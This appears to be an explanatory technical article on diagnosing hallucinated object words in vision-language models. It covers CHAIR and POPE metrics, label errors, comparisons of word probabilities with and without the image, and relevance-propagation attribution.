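# Diagnosing hallucinated object words in vision-language models: image evidence, co-occurrence and preceding text

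## Hallucinated object words and three possible causes

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes an image and some text as input and generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. People use these models to caption photographs and to answer questions about them. Sometimes a model names an object that is not in the image, an error researchers call object hallucination. A word that names such an object is a hallucinated object word, and a word that names an object in the image is a real object word.

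*Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) includes an example from a captioning model older and simpler than today's vision-language models. The model described a photograph of a meal as "A plate of food with broccoli and a fork," but the photograph showed no fork. The model may have mistaken something in the image for a fork, such as a strip of glare or the edge of a napkin. It may have learned in training that plates of food usually come with forks. Or "fork" may have been the most likely word to follow "broccoli and a." The caption would be the same in each case, but the fix would differ. A sharper view of the image would help if the model mistook glare for a fork, but would do little if the preceding words led it to "fork."

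### How the model chooses a word

Many hallucination experiments use LLaVA or its successors. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLaVA, an open model with a simple design. An image encoder g turns the image X into a grid of feature vectors, Z = g(X). The encoder is part of CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. A learned matrix W then converts each feature vector into a vector of the same length as the language model's word vectors, H = W · Z. The vectors in H are the visual tokens, each standing for part of the image. The language model reads them in one sequence with the user's prompt, treating them as additional prefix tokens (*From Pixels to Prompts*, 2026).

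From there on the model does what any language model does. It gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, picks one, appends it and starts again, so that the probability of a whole reply is a product over its tokens:

p(reply | image, prompt) = ∏ₜ p(wordₜ | image, prompt, preceding text)

The preceding text is what the model has written so far, excluding the user's prompt. All three inputs enter the same calculation, so the resulting number for "fork" doesn't show which of them raised it. The inputs are also not independent. "Broccoli" came partly from the image, but once the model wrote it, it became part of the preceding text for later words.

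### The three suspects

Image evidence is weak or confusable when the visual tokens carry too little information about a region, or information that fits the wrong object as well as the right one. *Watch Closely* (2025) points to objects that occupy a small area, which the visual side of the model may omit or misdescribe. But the fault may lie outside the encoder. *NoLan* (2026) took cases in which LLaVA hallucinated and tested its CLIP encoder alone by comparing the image with the phrase "A photo of a [object]". The encoder could detect whether the object was there, which suggests that the language model lost or overrode information from the encoder. The test doesn't prove this, because CLIP makes the comparison with one summary vector for the whole image, while LLaVA reads the grid of separate vectors.

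Co-occurrence is the tendency of two objects, or of an object and a scene, to appear together in training data. *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) found that more than half of the objects that four models hallucinated around a dining table were among the ten objects that most often appear with one.

The third possible cause is the preceding text. Rohrbach and colleagues noticed that hallucinated objects came late, on average at position 6 in sentences of 9 words, and that particular words tended to come before them, such as "sitting" or "top" before "dining table" and "kitchen" before "sink". Zhou, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, found that hallucinated objects also came late in the longer descriptions of newer models, and proposed that errors accumulate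 as the text grows.

A hallucinated word's late position in a caption is weak evidence that the preceding text caused it. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*, suggest that models may mention large, obvious objects first and small ones, which are harder to recognise, last. When they asked for the least obvious objects first, hallucinations could come much earlier in the caption. Poor image evidence may therefore explain a late hallucination. Zhou and colleagues also list uncertainty, measured as −log p of the object word, among the factors behind hallucination, but a low probability looks more like an effect that any of the three causes could produce.

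### Why the causes overlap

*When Prompts Override Vision* (2026) illustrates co-occurrence with an image that shows a table and no chair. A model that has learned the pairing may write "chair" for three reasons. The visual tokens of the table, here the companion object, can directly raise the probability of "chair" before the model has written anything. Or the model first writes "table", and that word raises the probability of "chair" much as it would in a text-only model. The pairing may also have become a default that makes "chair" likely in any description of a room. Covering the table in the image would block the first cause and deleting the word "table" would block the second, but neither would have much effect on the default.

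Such defaults can come from the training data. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA on 158,000 examples of conversations, detailed descriptions, and reasoning questions with answers. GPT-4 wrote these examples from captions and object coordinates, without access to the images. Li and colleagues suspect that synthetic data of this kind includes details that the images do not support, and a model trained on them would learn to add plausible objects.

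A hallucinated object word can depend on the image even when the model hasn't misread any part of it. For example, a visible table can prompt the word "chair" even if the model recognized the table correctly. Chen and colleagues encounter this problem when they replace the image with a blank grey one and sort hallucinations by whether the word still appears. They call those that do language-based, and warn that the rest may still include language-driven errors that the image also influenced.

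Park, Kim and Kim (2025), in *HalLoc*, write the distinction as inequalities. With A for the correct answer, A_hal for the hallucinated one, Q for the text and I for the image:

- language prior: P(A_hal | Q) > P(A | Q)
- image prior: P(A_hal | I) > P(A | I)
- language-image prior: P(A_hal | I, Q) > P(A | I, Q)

All of these causes can apply to the same word. The last one applies whenever the model, given both inputs, favors the wrong answer, so it describes the error more than it explains it. Q also combines the user's prompt with the preceding text, but diagnosing captions requires separating them.

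Weak image evidence and preceding text also reinforce each other. *Watch Closely* observes that an error from the visual side can induce further errors from the language side. This makes it hard to divide a hallucination among its causes. If the visible table and the written word "table" are each enough to produce "chair", removing only one leaves the hallucination in place, and neither appears to be a cause. The causes' shares therefore need not add up to 100%.

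### Checking the label first

None of this matters if the object is in the image after all. For captions the standard measure is CHAIR, short for Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance, which Rohrbach and colleagues introduced. It has a version per object and a version per sentence:

CHAIRᵢ = hallucinated objects / all objects mentioned

CHAIRₛ = sentences with a hallucinated object / all sentences

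The procedure works on MSCOCO, a collection of photographs in which annotators marked 80 kinds of object. A program splits the caption into words, makes plurals singular and maps synonyms to the 80 categories, so that "player" counts as a person. A separate rule stops "hot dog" from counting as a dog. An object counts as real if it appears in the annotators' object labels or in any of the captions that people wrote for the same image. Both sources are needed because people often fail to mention labeled objects, while the labels include dining tables but not the coffee tables that people also call "table". If the caption is "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench" and the picture has no bench, CHAIRᵢ is 1/3 and CHAIRₛ is 1.

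String matching also makes mistakes. Chen and colleagues dropped "orange" from their analysis because the program kept counting the colour as the fruit. The score also depends on how the prompt is worded. When Li and colleagues asked LLaVA for "a brief description" instead of "a short caption", its captions grew by about 40% and CHAIRᵢ rose from 10.5% to 18.8%. CHAIR also doesn't measure recall, as *THRONE* (2024) points out, so a model can score well by mentioning very few objects.

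Li and colleagues designed POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation) to avoid the parsing. It counts a model's yes and no answers to questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" The usual version uses 500 MSCOCO images with six questions each, three about objects listed in the annotations and three about objects that are not. The absent objects are chosen in one of three ways: random, popular (the most frequent objects in the dataset) or adversarial (the objects that most often accompany those present). POPE is a narrower test than captioning because the question names the object and the model has written nothing yet, so its own earlier text cannot cause the error. Some early models also said yes to nearly everything. LLaVA did so for 95% to 99% of the questions, so its answers reveal a bias toward yes but very little about what it recognized in the images.

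Both measures inherit the errors of MSCOCO. Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *RePOPE*, had two people re-label all 500 POPE images by consensus. Their results for the two kinds of question differ sharply:

| POPE's label | Questions | Wrong | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | all (the same in every sampling) | 9.3% | 13.8% |
| No | random | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| No | popular | 2.6% | 4.4% |
| No | adversarial | 2.2% | 7.3% |

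A wrong "no" label makes a correct answer look like a hallucination. The annotators had missed people behind glass, chairs behind a tennis player and a stripe of carrot in a coleslaw. These errors are rare overall, but nearly one label in ten is wrong or doubtful on the adversarial questions, which people use to study co-occurrence. This makes sense because an object that usually accompanies the visible ones is more likely to be there, half hidden. A wrong "yes" label hides a hallucination, as when the annotation calls a scooter a motorcycle and the model agrees. On the random questions, correcting the labels nearly doubled the false positives of most models; Ovis2-4B's rose from 24 to 49. The corrections also moved InternVL2.5-26B from first to tenth place in average F1 score (which combines precision and recall).

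A count in *SpecLook* (2026) is more useful for diagnosing single errors. Its system answers some POPE questions from a single view of the image, and 234 of those answers were wrong under the original labels. Under RePOPE's labels, 137 of the 234 are correct, 41 are discarded as ambiguous, and 56 are still wrong. Some of the 234 may have been mistaken "no" answers, which are not hallucinations. Even so, anyone studying causes with the original labels would have spent most of their effort explaining errors the model did not make, so the first step in a diagnosis is to check the image.

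### An early attempt to separate image from text

Rohrbach and colleagues also made the first well-known attempt to tell the causes apart, using two reference models. An image classifier with the same visual features as the captioning models gave P(word | image) without any text. A language model trained on MSCOCO captions predicted each word from the earlier words, without the image. They then checked which model's predictions each caption's object words more closely matched. Image consistency was the average probability from the classifier, and language consistency was based on the reciprocal of the word's rank in the language model's predictions. In the fork example, the classifier predicted bowl, broccoli, carrot and dining table, while the language model ranked fork first.

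To see what drives the balance, they removed parts of one captioning model, TopDown, step by step. The full version had a CHAIRᵢ of 7.5%. Replacing its attention mechanism, which weights image regions for each word, with a plain average raised the figure only to 9.5%, while removing the spatial map of image features raised it to 17.8%. The versions that hallucinated less tended to make errors like the classifier's, and those that hallucinated more made errors like the language model's. Over the course of training, one model's errors shifted from resembling the language model's to resembling the classifier's, so it may have learned to write fluently before it learned to use the picture.

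The finding is consistent with the idea that captioning models rely more on the language prior, their tendency to produce a word from text and training statistics alone, when they have too little information from the image. But resemblance to a reference model is indirect evidence. The classifier learned from the same photographs as the captioning models, so it may also have learned which objects occur together, and might predict a fork because it recognised a plate. An error that resembles the classifier's could therefore come from misreading a region of the image or from recognising an object that often appears with the hallucinated one. The comparison also averages over whole captions and models, so it can't show what caused a particular hallucinated word.

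### Attribution scores and interventions

Later methods examine individual words. One of the two kinds, attribution, assigns the model's output to parts of its input, as scores or as a heat map. *Explain and Improve* (Sun, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2020) adapted layer-wise relevance propagation to captioning models. This technique passes a word's score backwards through the network, layer by layer, until every pixel and every earlier word has a share. The share is positive if that input supported the word being explained and negative if it opposed it. Maps of attention weights are more common and show where in the image the model attended, but Sun and colleagues note that they cannot separate the image's contribution from the text's.

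An intervention changes one part of the input or the computation and measures the effect. For a change to the image, the effect on a word is

Δ = log p(word | image, prompt, preceding text) − log p(word | changed image, prompt, preceding text)

The preceding text has to stay fixed, or the model may write a different sentence where the word doesn't fit. Feeding the model a fixed preceding text is called teacher forcing.

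An image region can receive high attention even when the model does not need it to produce the word. *Same Attention, Different Truths* (2026) masked the regions that received most attention when the model wrote a hallucinated word. Some of the words disappeared, but others remained and the attention moved elsewhere. Attention scores can also mislead when compared across many words. *HaloProbe* (Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues, 2026) reports that apparent differences in attention between hallucinated and real object words reverse or vanish when the analysis accounts for a word's position and for repeated mentions of the object.

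Interventions come closer to identifying causes, but they show only the effect of the change actually made, including its side effects. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that suppressing selected internal components cut object hallucination by up to 76% while lowering accuracy by at most 2 percentage points. This is good evidence that the components matter, but it doesn't show whether a misread region or a familiar pairing activated them. Text edits have a similar problem, because deleting the sentences before a word removes their content and also moves the word nearer the start of the caption. Chen and colleagues therefore also tested replacing those sentences with neutral ones. For two attention-based hallucination scores, the shift in position accounted for 93% and 98% of the drop that deletion had caused.

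## Comparing the word's probability with and without the image

Once someone has checked that the object is absent from the image, the simplest test is to rerun the model on the same text without the image. If a hallucinated "fork" is still likely without the photograph, a misread patch of glare is a poor explanation for it. If the word becomes much less likely, something in the photograph was raising its probability.

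### Running the test

For the caption "A plate of food with broccoli and a fork", the test has four steps:

1. Cut the caption just before the suspect word, leaving "A plate of food with broccoli and a".
2. Give the model the image, the original prompt and this text, and record the probability of "fork" as the next token.
3. Remove the image or put a substitute in its place, keep the prompt and the text the same (teacher forcing), and record the probability again.
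4. Divide the first probability by the second and take the natural logarithm.

The result is the measure Δ defined earlier, with the substitute as the changed image. It is expressed in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. A positive value means the image raised the word's probability, a negative value means the image lowered it, and zero means the image had no effect on it.

The probability of a word that spans several tokens is the product of its tokens' probabilities. *Revisit What You See* (Cho and Kim, 2025) avoided this calculation by keeping only 190 of the 275 hallucinated words in its captions. Each of the 190 was a single token, and at least one object in the image also had a single-token word.

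Suppose a caption contains a hallucinated "chair" and a real "dog" (the numbers are invented). "Chair" has a probability of 0.40 with the image and 0.25 without it, so the image multiplies its probability by 1.6, an increase of 0.47 nats in log-probability. "Dog" has a probability of 0.60 with the image and 0.02 without it, a factor of 30, or 3.40 nats. Without the image, the model would still have been fairly likely to write "chair" at that point, but it would hardly ever have written "dog".

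The choice of cut-off is less clear. Shen, Wu and Rajan (2026), in *Reducing Object Hallucination in LVLMs via Emphasizing Image-Negative Tokens*, use a relative difference instead of a logarithm. They subtract the word's probability without the image from its probability with the image, then divide by the larger of the two. They call a token image-positive if the result is at least 0.25, image-negative if it is below −0.25, and image-invariant in between. A cut-off of 0.25 corresponds to only 0.29 nats. "Chair" scores 0.375 and counts as image-positive, although the model seems to have barely needed the image for it compared with "dog".

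A third version of the measure comes from Ma, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing is Believing*. They compare log-odds, log [p / (1 − p)], which makes a difference for words that are already likely without the image. The table adds a real "fork" of this kind:

| Word (invented) | With image | Without image | Log ratio | Relative difference | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "chair", hallucinated | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.375 | 0.69 |
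| "dog", real | 0.60 | 0.02 | 3.40 | 0.97 | 4.30 |
| "fork", real | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 2.40 |

If a word already has a probability of 0.90 without the image, its log ratio can't rise far above zero, so the real "fork" appears to depend less on the image than the hallucinated "chair". Log-odds reverse this order. A small log ratio therefore doesn't show that a word is hallucinated. It means that the model could have produced the word without the image, which is also true of many words for objects that are in the image.

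### Choosing a substitute

A plain grey image is a convenient substitute because the encoder turns it into visual tokens as usual, so the sequence keeps its length and format. But those tokens still represent a flat grey surface, which may make the model assign higher probability to words that suit a blank picture.

Zhang, Zhan and Wang (2026), in *When Visual Signals Mislead*, checked how much the choice of substitute matters for yes/no questions. In all three models they tested, scores with a grey image correlated above 0.90 with scores from black, white and random-noise images. Scores with no image also agreed with the grey-image scores for Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3.5, but they make no such claim for the third model, LLaVA-1.5. A high correlation means that the substitutes rank the questions in much the same order, but the log ratio depends on the level of each probability, which could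 still differ.

Adding noise to an image can leave part of it visible. Shen and colleagues use a noise scale from 0 (the clean image) to 1,000 (nothing but noise) and stop at 900, where the model can still detect a little of the image. What remains can raise the word's probability in the run "without" the image, which makes the image's contribution look smaller than it was.

Deleting the visual tokens removes the image completely, but it also moves every word after them earlier by the number of tokens deleted. Cho and Kim's 500 images produced 173,173 visual tokens, so the shift would be about 346 positions per image. The prompt also still includes the instruction to describe the missing image, a combination that may have been rare in training.

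Whichever substitute is used, the model has still been trained on image captions, so its no-image probability can differ from that of an ordinary text-only model. Each substitute also has its own side effects, so it makes sense to try two and to distrust any conclusion that changes with the substitute.

### Image content in the preceding text

All the substitutes share a more serious problem. The model generated the preceding text with the image as input, so that text already contains some of what the image showed. If a caption begins "A kitchen with a stove and a", those words identify the scene as a kitchen even in the run without the image.

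Shen and colleagues give an example in which this happens within a single name. When their model wrote "Nintendo Wii console", the first token, "N", and "console" both depended on the image. The tokens in between were about as likely with a noisy image as with a clean one, because they followed from the text once the model had written "N".

The log ratio therefore measures only what the image adds when the model generates the word. Suppose a visible table led the model to write "table", and that word then led to "chair". The image contributed to "chair" indirectly, but the ratio for "chair" could still be close to zero, because removing the image at that point leaves "table" in the text. Image information carried by the preceding text can raise the no-image probability of any word that suits the scene, which makes the language prior look stronger than it is. Separating this effect from the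 language prior requires editing the preceding text.

### Evidence for the language prior

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *MLLM Can See?*, had LLaVA-1.5-7B describe 500 MSCOCO images. They collected each hallucinated object word and the text before it, such as "Additionally, there is a" before "car". They then gave the model the preceding text without the image and listed the most likely next tokens that together hold about 90% of the probability. The hallucinated token was among them in 91.05% of cases.

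The 91% figure is high, but a word can be a candidate even if its probability is low. Dozens of nouns can follow "there is a", and a word with a probability of 0.02 may count as a candidate along with one at 0.25. The real "dog" from the invented example might qualify too. Wang and colleagues give no rate for real object words, so the 91% can't show that hallucinated words depend on the language prior more than other words do.

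They also used the logit lens, which converts a model's internal vectors into word scores by passing them through its output layer. In the 32-layer model, tokens for real objects often scored higher than the hallucinated token somewhere between layers 20 and 28, but fell behind it by the last layer. Their remedy, DeCo, adds the scores from one of these earlier layers to the final ones. It reduced the share of LLaVA-1.5 captions with a hallucinated object from 45.0% to 37.8%. These results are decent evidence that the model had useful information about the image and failed to use it. They don't show that the language prior was the reason, because misleading visual tokens could also raise the hallucinated token's score in the late layers, so that part of the argument rests on the 91%.

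*NoLan* relies on yes/no questions from the random version of POPE. Its main evidence is the test of the CLIP encoder alone, on questions that LLaVA-1.5 had answered wrongly. The encoder reached an accuracy of 83.01%, a precision of 83.71% and a recall of 98.33%. If "positive" means that the object is present, these three numbers are enough to work out which errors they describe:

| Per 100 wrong answers by LLaVA-1.5 | Number | Encoder correct |
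|---|---|---|
| Object present, LLaVA said no | about 82 | about 80 |
| Object absent, LLaVA said yes | about 18 | about 3 |

LLaVA-1.5's overall scores on the same kind of question, an accuracy of 83.29% and an F1 score of 81.33%, imply almost the same split, so the assumption is probably right. Most of the errors, then, were objects that LLaVA had missed. When LLaVA instead reported an absent object, the encoder check usually made the same mistake. The image evidence may have been confusable, or the check's threshold may have been too loose, since it answered "present" for about 96 of every 100 questions. Either way, the 83% is not evidence that the encoder gets absent objects right and the language model overrides it.

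*NoLan* also compares the model's whole output distribution with and without the image, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This is the log ratio from the test above, averaged over all tokens, weighted by their probability with the image. The divergence was 0.46 for wrong answers and 1.20 for correct ones, so the image changed the model's output less when the answer was wrong. But the wrong answers came from the same POPE questions, and if about four in five were missed objects, the comparison mostly describes the model failing to notice objects rather than hallucinating them.

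Cho and Kim's experiment is closer to the problem of captions. Qwen2.5-VL-7B described 500 MSCOCO images in detail, and they replayed each caption by teacher forcing with all visual tokens removed. At every position they recorded the highest score of any word for an object in the image, and the highest score of any word for an absent object. The averages were:

| Positions in the captions | Condition | Best present object | Best absent object |
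|---|---|---|---|
| All 88,706 tokens | with image | 24.49 | 20.24 |
| All 88,706 tokens | without image | 21.83 | 22.66 |
| 190 hallucinated words | with image | 32.00 | 36.44 |
| 190 hallucinated words | without image | 30.26 | 35.23 |

Averaged over all positions, present objects score higher than absent ones with the visual tokens and lower without them, so the image does help the model favour objects that are there. The median difference favours absent objects in both conditions, though by less with the image. This is partly because most positions in a caption call for words like "the" or "on", and the list of absent objects is usually much longer than the list of present ones, so its maximum tends to be higher.

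At the hallucinated words, removing the image doesn't reverse the ranking. When the model is given the image, the absent object necessarily leads, because these are the positions where the model chose it. But it also leads without the image, by a similar margin (4.97 against 4.44). Cho and Kim found no significant effect of the image on this margin (p = 0.95).

This is stronger evidence for the language prior than the 91%, because it compares absent and present objects at the same positions. Leakage remains a problem, though. Over all positions, removing the image lowered the average score of words for present objects only from 24.49 to 21.83. This could be because the caption still contained information from the image, but Cho and Kim didn't test that. Also, the absent object that scores highest without the image may not be the one the model wrote.

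Shen and colleagues sorted the words in 500 image descriptions from a fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B into their three groups. Most hallucinated objects were image-invariant, but so were most real ones, so a word's being image-invariant is little evidence of whether it is hallucinated. They also report that about 95% of hallucinations occur within three tokens of an image-invariant token, and only about half within three tokens of an image-positive one. They conclude that these hallucinations come mainly from the language side. But they also say that the image has little influence on most tokens, so almost every word in such a text would have an image-invariant token nearby.

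They fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B with extra weight on either image-positive or image-negative tokens. Extra weight on image-positive tokens raised the share of captions with a hallucination from 54.2% to 56.8% when they trained on 23,000 detailed descriptions, but lowered it from 57.0% to 52.2% when they trained on 150,000 mixed instructions. Extra weight on image-negative tokens lowered the share in both cases, to 51.2% and 48.8%. If hallucinations came simply from giving too little attention to the image, extra weight on image-positive tokens should have reduced them on both datasets.

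Another way to check the language-prior explanation is to subtract the no-image prediction while the model writes. *NoLan* does this by adding a multiple of the difference between the logits with and without the image, and it raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on POPE's adversarial MSCOCO questions from 78.96% to 83.83%. Captions have been harder to improve with Visual Contrastive Decoding (VCD), a similar method that subtracts the prediction for a noisy image. When Wang and colleagues ran VCD on four models, the share of captions with a hallucinated object rose for three of them. In Shen and colleagues' experiments it rose in four of five comparisons, once by only 0.2 points. Subtraction can fail even if the language prior causes hallucinations, because it also penalises true words that the text makes likely. Still, these results are a reason not to assume that gains on yes/no questions will carry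 over to captions.

### Evidence against it, from attributes

Zhang and colleagues challenge the language-prior explanation, though they studied attributes rather than objects. They asked three models whether an object in an image had a certain colour, material or state, for example whether a jacket was leather. They used 3,597 questions to which the correct answer was no, which gave 10,791 cases across the three models. For each case they computed the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no", once with the real image (the visual margin) and once with a grey one (the prior margin). The visual margin had a rank correlation of 0.755 to 0.835 with the model's errors, depending on the model, compared with only 0.066 to 0.177 for the prior margin.

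The comparison is lopsided. A model answers yes when its visual margin is above zero, and on these questions every yes is an error. The visual margin therefore determines the outcome that it is supposed to predict. Nor is it purely visual, as the study's own formula makes clear:

log-odds of yes with the image = contribution of the image + language prior

It would be fairer to compare the prior margin with the difference between the two margins, which approximates the image's contribution alone. The same problem affects a second result. The models made no errors in the 278 cases where they favoured yes with the grey image and no with the real image, but no errors were possible there, because a model that favours no with the real image has given the correct answer.

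The weak result for the prior margin is more informative. If the language prior decided these answers, a higher prior margin toward yes on a grey square should mean more errors on the real image, but it barely did. The prior margin alone predicted errors with 58.5% to 59.0% accuracy, compared with 57.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. Colour was a partial exception. Across 49 colour words, the correlation between a word's average prior margin and its false yes answers was 0.42, compared with 0.03 for materials.

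In line with these results, subtracting a calibrated share of the prior margin cut Qwen2.5-VL's false "yes" answers about colour from 33.8% to 22.2% but did not change those about materials. Zhang and colleagues attribute the improvement to a better decision threshold, but it would also be expected if the prior contributed to the colour errors.

Some of the errors were again in the labels. Of 20 objects that the model was marked wrong for calling steel, 18 did look metallic. Labeling did not explain the errors involving rubber, paper and leather, which the study traces to weak or misdirected visual information.

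It is uncertain how far this applies to hallucinated objects. Telling leather from denim depends on fine texture, while a hallucinated fork may have no counterpart in the image. The model also answers before it has written any text of its own, as in POPE. The study is a good reason not to attribute every visual error to the language prior, but it doesn't test captions in which the model gradually moves toward naming a familiar object.

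### Priors differ between models

The run without the image has to use the same model that made the error, because one model's no-image probability is a poor estimate of another's. Ma and colleagues asked six models questions without images and found that their answers agreed less than 80% of the time. Qwen2.5-VL-3B, for instance, gave a high probability to "pink" when asked for the colour of a dolphin. Such differences also weaken the early comparison by Rohrbach and colleagues, who used a separate language model to approximate what the captioning models might have written without the image.

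Ma and colleagues also found that models could answer more than 15% of the questions in existing benchmarks correctly without the image. Some of these correct answers were luck. When asked for the date of the spring equinox, Qwen3-VL-2B gave the four options probabilities between 20.8% and 28.3%, so its correct first choice was weak evidence that it knew the answer. In captions too, the word that ranks first without the image may have only a slight lead, so its probability is worth recording as well as its rank.

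Their own benchmark has 4,500 questions about unusual scenes, such as a square watermelon. They first recorded each model's answer without the image. They then counted how often the model kept that answer when given the image, leaving out questions it had already answered correctly. GPT-5.5 kept its answer in 26.0% of cases and the smallest LLaVA-OneVision model in 72.1%. In all six families of open models, the largest model kept its no-image answer less often than the smallest. In Qwen2.5-VL, for example, the rate was 63.2% for the smallest model and 37.0% for the largest. These results are evidence against the paper's conclusion that larger models do no better on this test.

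These rates come from multiple-choice questions about scenes chosen to defy expectations, so they can't be used to estimate how many hallucinated caption words come from the language prior. But they suggest that the LLaVA-1.5 results, which make up much of the evidence above, may overstate the prior's influence in newer and larger models.

### Which part of the image mattered

Suppose the probability of "fork" falls from 0.40 to 0.02 when the image is replaced, a log ratio of 3.00 nats. The image raised the word's probability, but the test replaces the whole image, so it can't show which region was responsible or whether the model misread it. The model might have mistaken glare for a fork, or it might have correctly recognised a plate and predicted "fork" because the two often appear together.

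A ratio near zero can also hide effects within the image, because one region may raise the word's probability while another lowers it. Finding out whether the glare or the plate led to "fork" requires changing each separately.

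## Dividing the word's score between the image and the preceding words

Changing every image region and every preceding word separately can take hundreds of runs for a single word. Some attribution methods avoid this by dividing the score the model gave the word among all the inputs at once. If the logit of "fork" is 8, for example, a method might assign 3 to a patch of glare, 1 to the plate and 4 to the words "broccoli and a". Different methods divide the same score differently, and it is hard to check which division is right, so these numbers alone don't establish whether the glare or the plate led to "fork".

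### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Sun and colleagues adapted to captioning models, starts with the word's logit and works backwards through the network. Each unit in a layer computes a weighted sum of its inputs. If input i has the value yᵢ and the weight wᵢⱼ connects it to unit j, it contributes yᵢwᵢⱼ to that unit's sum, zⱼ. LRP hands the unit's relevance, Rⱼ, back to its inputs in proportion to these contributions:

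Rᵢ←ⱼ = Rⱼ · yᵢwᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε · sign(zⱼ))

The small number ε keeps the denominator away from zero. Most inputs feed several units, so an input's relevance is the sum of the shares it receives from all of them. The calculation repeats layer by layer until it reaches the pixels and the preceding words.

Suppose a unit has a relevance of 2, and its two inputs contribute +6 and −2 to its sum of 4. The first input gets 2 × 6/4 = 3 and the second gets 2 × (−2)/4 = −1, which still add up to 2. In LRP, the first input counts as support for the word and the second as opposition to it. Sun and colleagues found some evidence for this interpretation. For words their models got right, positive relevance fell inside the object's bounding box more than negative relevance did.

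A preceding word's relevance is the sum over all the numbers in its word vector. The image's total is the sum over its pixels or, in a model like LLaVA, over its visual tokens. Together the totals give back the score:

logit ≈ relevance of the image + relevance of the prompt + relevance of the preceding text

The two sides are only approximately equal because ε and the constant terms inside the units absorb some of the relevance.

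The preceding text helps determine which parts of the image the model attends to, so it affects the word partly through the image. Sun and colleagues treat the attention weights as fixed numbers and pass relevance only to the features that the weights multiply. If "broccoli and a" made the model attend to the glare, their method assigns all the relevance of what the model found there to the glare and none to those words, which overstates the image's importance.

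### A case study with two small captioning models

Sun and colleagues trained two captioning models on MSCOCO and on Flickr30K, another set of captioned photographs. Both models were small by today's standards and used an LSTM, an older kind of network that processes text one word at a time. They took no prompt, so the preceding words were the only text that could receive relevance. One of the models, Ada-LSTM, also had a built-in gate. For each word, the gate computed a weight β between 0 and 1 for text information and gave the image the remaining 1 − β.

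The study shows LRP maps for hallucinated words in six captions, among them "A person sitting on a bench with a skateboard". In five maps, negative relevance outweighed positive relevance, and Sun and colleagues concluded that the model had produced those words mainly from the text. The map for the sixth caption, "A man holding a banana in his hand", showed positive relevance on a yellow frisbee, which the model had apparently mistaken for a banana.

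A diagnosis needs this distinction, and the arithmetic behind it is reasonable. If the image's total is negative and the logit is positive, the preceding words' total must be larger than the logit. But six illustrations can't show how common either pattern is.

The relevance assigned to the preceding words is also hard to interpret. For the caption "A red fire hydrant sitting in the grass in a field", Sun and colleagues suggest that the evidence for "field" might include "sitting", "in" and "a". Those words make some noun likely, but they would support "park" or "yard" nearly as well. A high text score can therefore reflect grammar rather than a learned link to a particular object.

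To check whether LRP finds the words that matter, they deleted the three preceding words with the highest relevance. They then fed the model the shortened text by teacher forcing, with the image unchanged, and measured how far the target word's probability fell. They did this on MSCOCO for words after the sixth position, which included 3,710 object words from Ada-LSTM and 3,359 from the other model. Deleting the words LRP picked lowered the probability more often, and by more on average, than deleting random words or those picked by the other attribution methods.

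This is decent evidence that the model used the words LRP identified. It is weaker evidence about hallucination, because the test covered object words in general. Deleting three words can also leave a broken sentence, and random deletion only partly controls for that. If LRP tends to pick the "a" just before the noun, removing it could do more damage than removing a random word, whatever the noun is.

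### Testing the maps on 1,742 words

Sun and colleagues then tested whether the image maps differ between real and hallucinated words in general. They ran Ada-LSTM on Flickr30K and looked at the 20 most frequent object words, which gave 1,027 real and 715 hallucinated cases. They reduced each map to one number, such as its mean or maximum, and measured how well that number separated the two groups.

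The measure was the AUC, short for area under the curve. If one real word and one hallucinated word are drawn at random, the AUC is the probability that the real one has the higher score. A coin toss would give 0.5 and perfect separation would give 1. The main results were:

| Number taken from the map | LRP | Grad-CAM | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% quantile (5% of pixels score lower) | 0.602 | 0.594 | 0.560 |
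| Median | 0.582 | 0.573 | 0.514 |
| Mean | 0.580 | 0.586 | 0.531 |
| Maximum | 0.517 | 0.558 | 0.517 |

The best LRP score ranked the real word above the hallucinated one in about 60 of 100 pairs, only a little better than chance. The model's own gate value, 1 − β, did just as well, with an AUC of 0.6005, and needed no backward calculation. With this many words, each figure has a sampling error of about 0.014, so the gap of 0.002 between LRP and the gate is too small to separate them. The LRP figure is also the highest of the 20 that Sun and colleagues computed from five methods on the same words.

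LRP's maximum scored only 0.517, so the strongest supporting pixel was about as strong for hallucinated words as for real ones. Most of the difference was in the pixels with low or negative relevance.

The test is a little unfair to LRP as a diagnostic tool because it measures how well LRP detects hallucinated words, not how well it identifies their causes. The "banana" had positive image relevance, as expected for a misread frisbee, and a word for an object that is in the image can come mostly from the text, so even a method that identified every cause correctly would score below 1. Also, half of the 20 words name people, such as "boy", "woman" and "children". Some of those errors may be a wrong age or number, which is closer to misreading the image than to inventing an object. Still, the result gives little reason to think the pattern in five of the six maps holds for hallucinated words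 in general.

Sun and colleagues also used relevance to fine-tune the models. They multiplied the features entering the last layer by weights between 0 and 2, with higher weights for features that supported the word. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, this raised the precision of frequent object words in all eight comparisons on Flickr30K and in five of eight on MSCOCO. The weights applied to both image and text features, so the gains don't show which had caused the errors.

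### Relevance scores in newer models

Later work applies similar calculations to vision-language models. For each new token, *GLIMPSE* (2025) scores the visual tokens, the prompt and the text already written. It combines attention with gradients and gives deeper layers more weight, on the assumption that they carry more of the meaning. The scores therefore depend partly on an assumption made before anyone examined the model.

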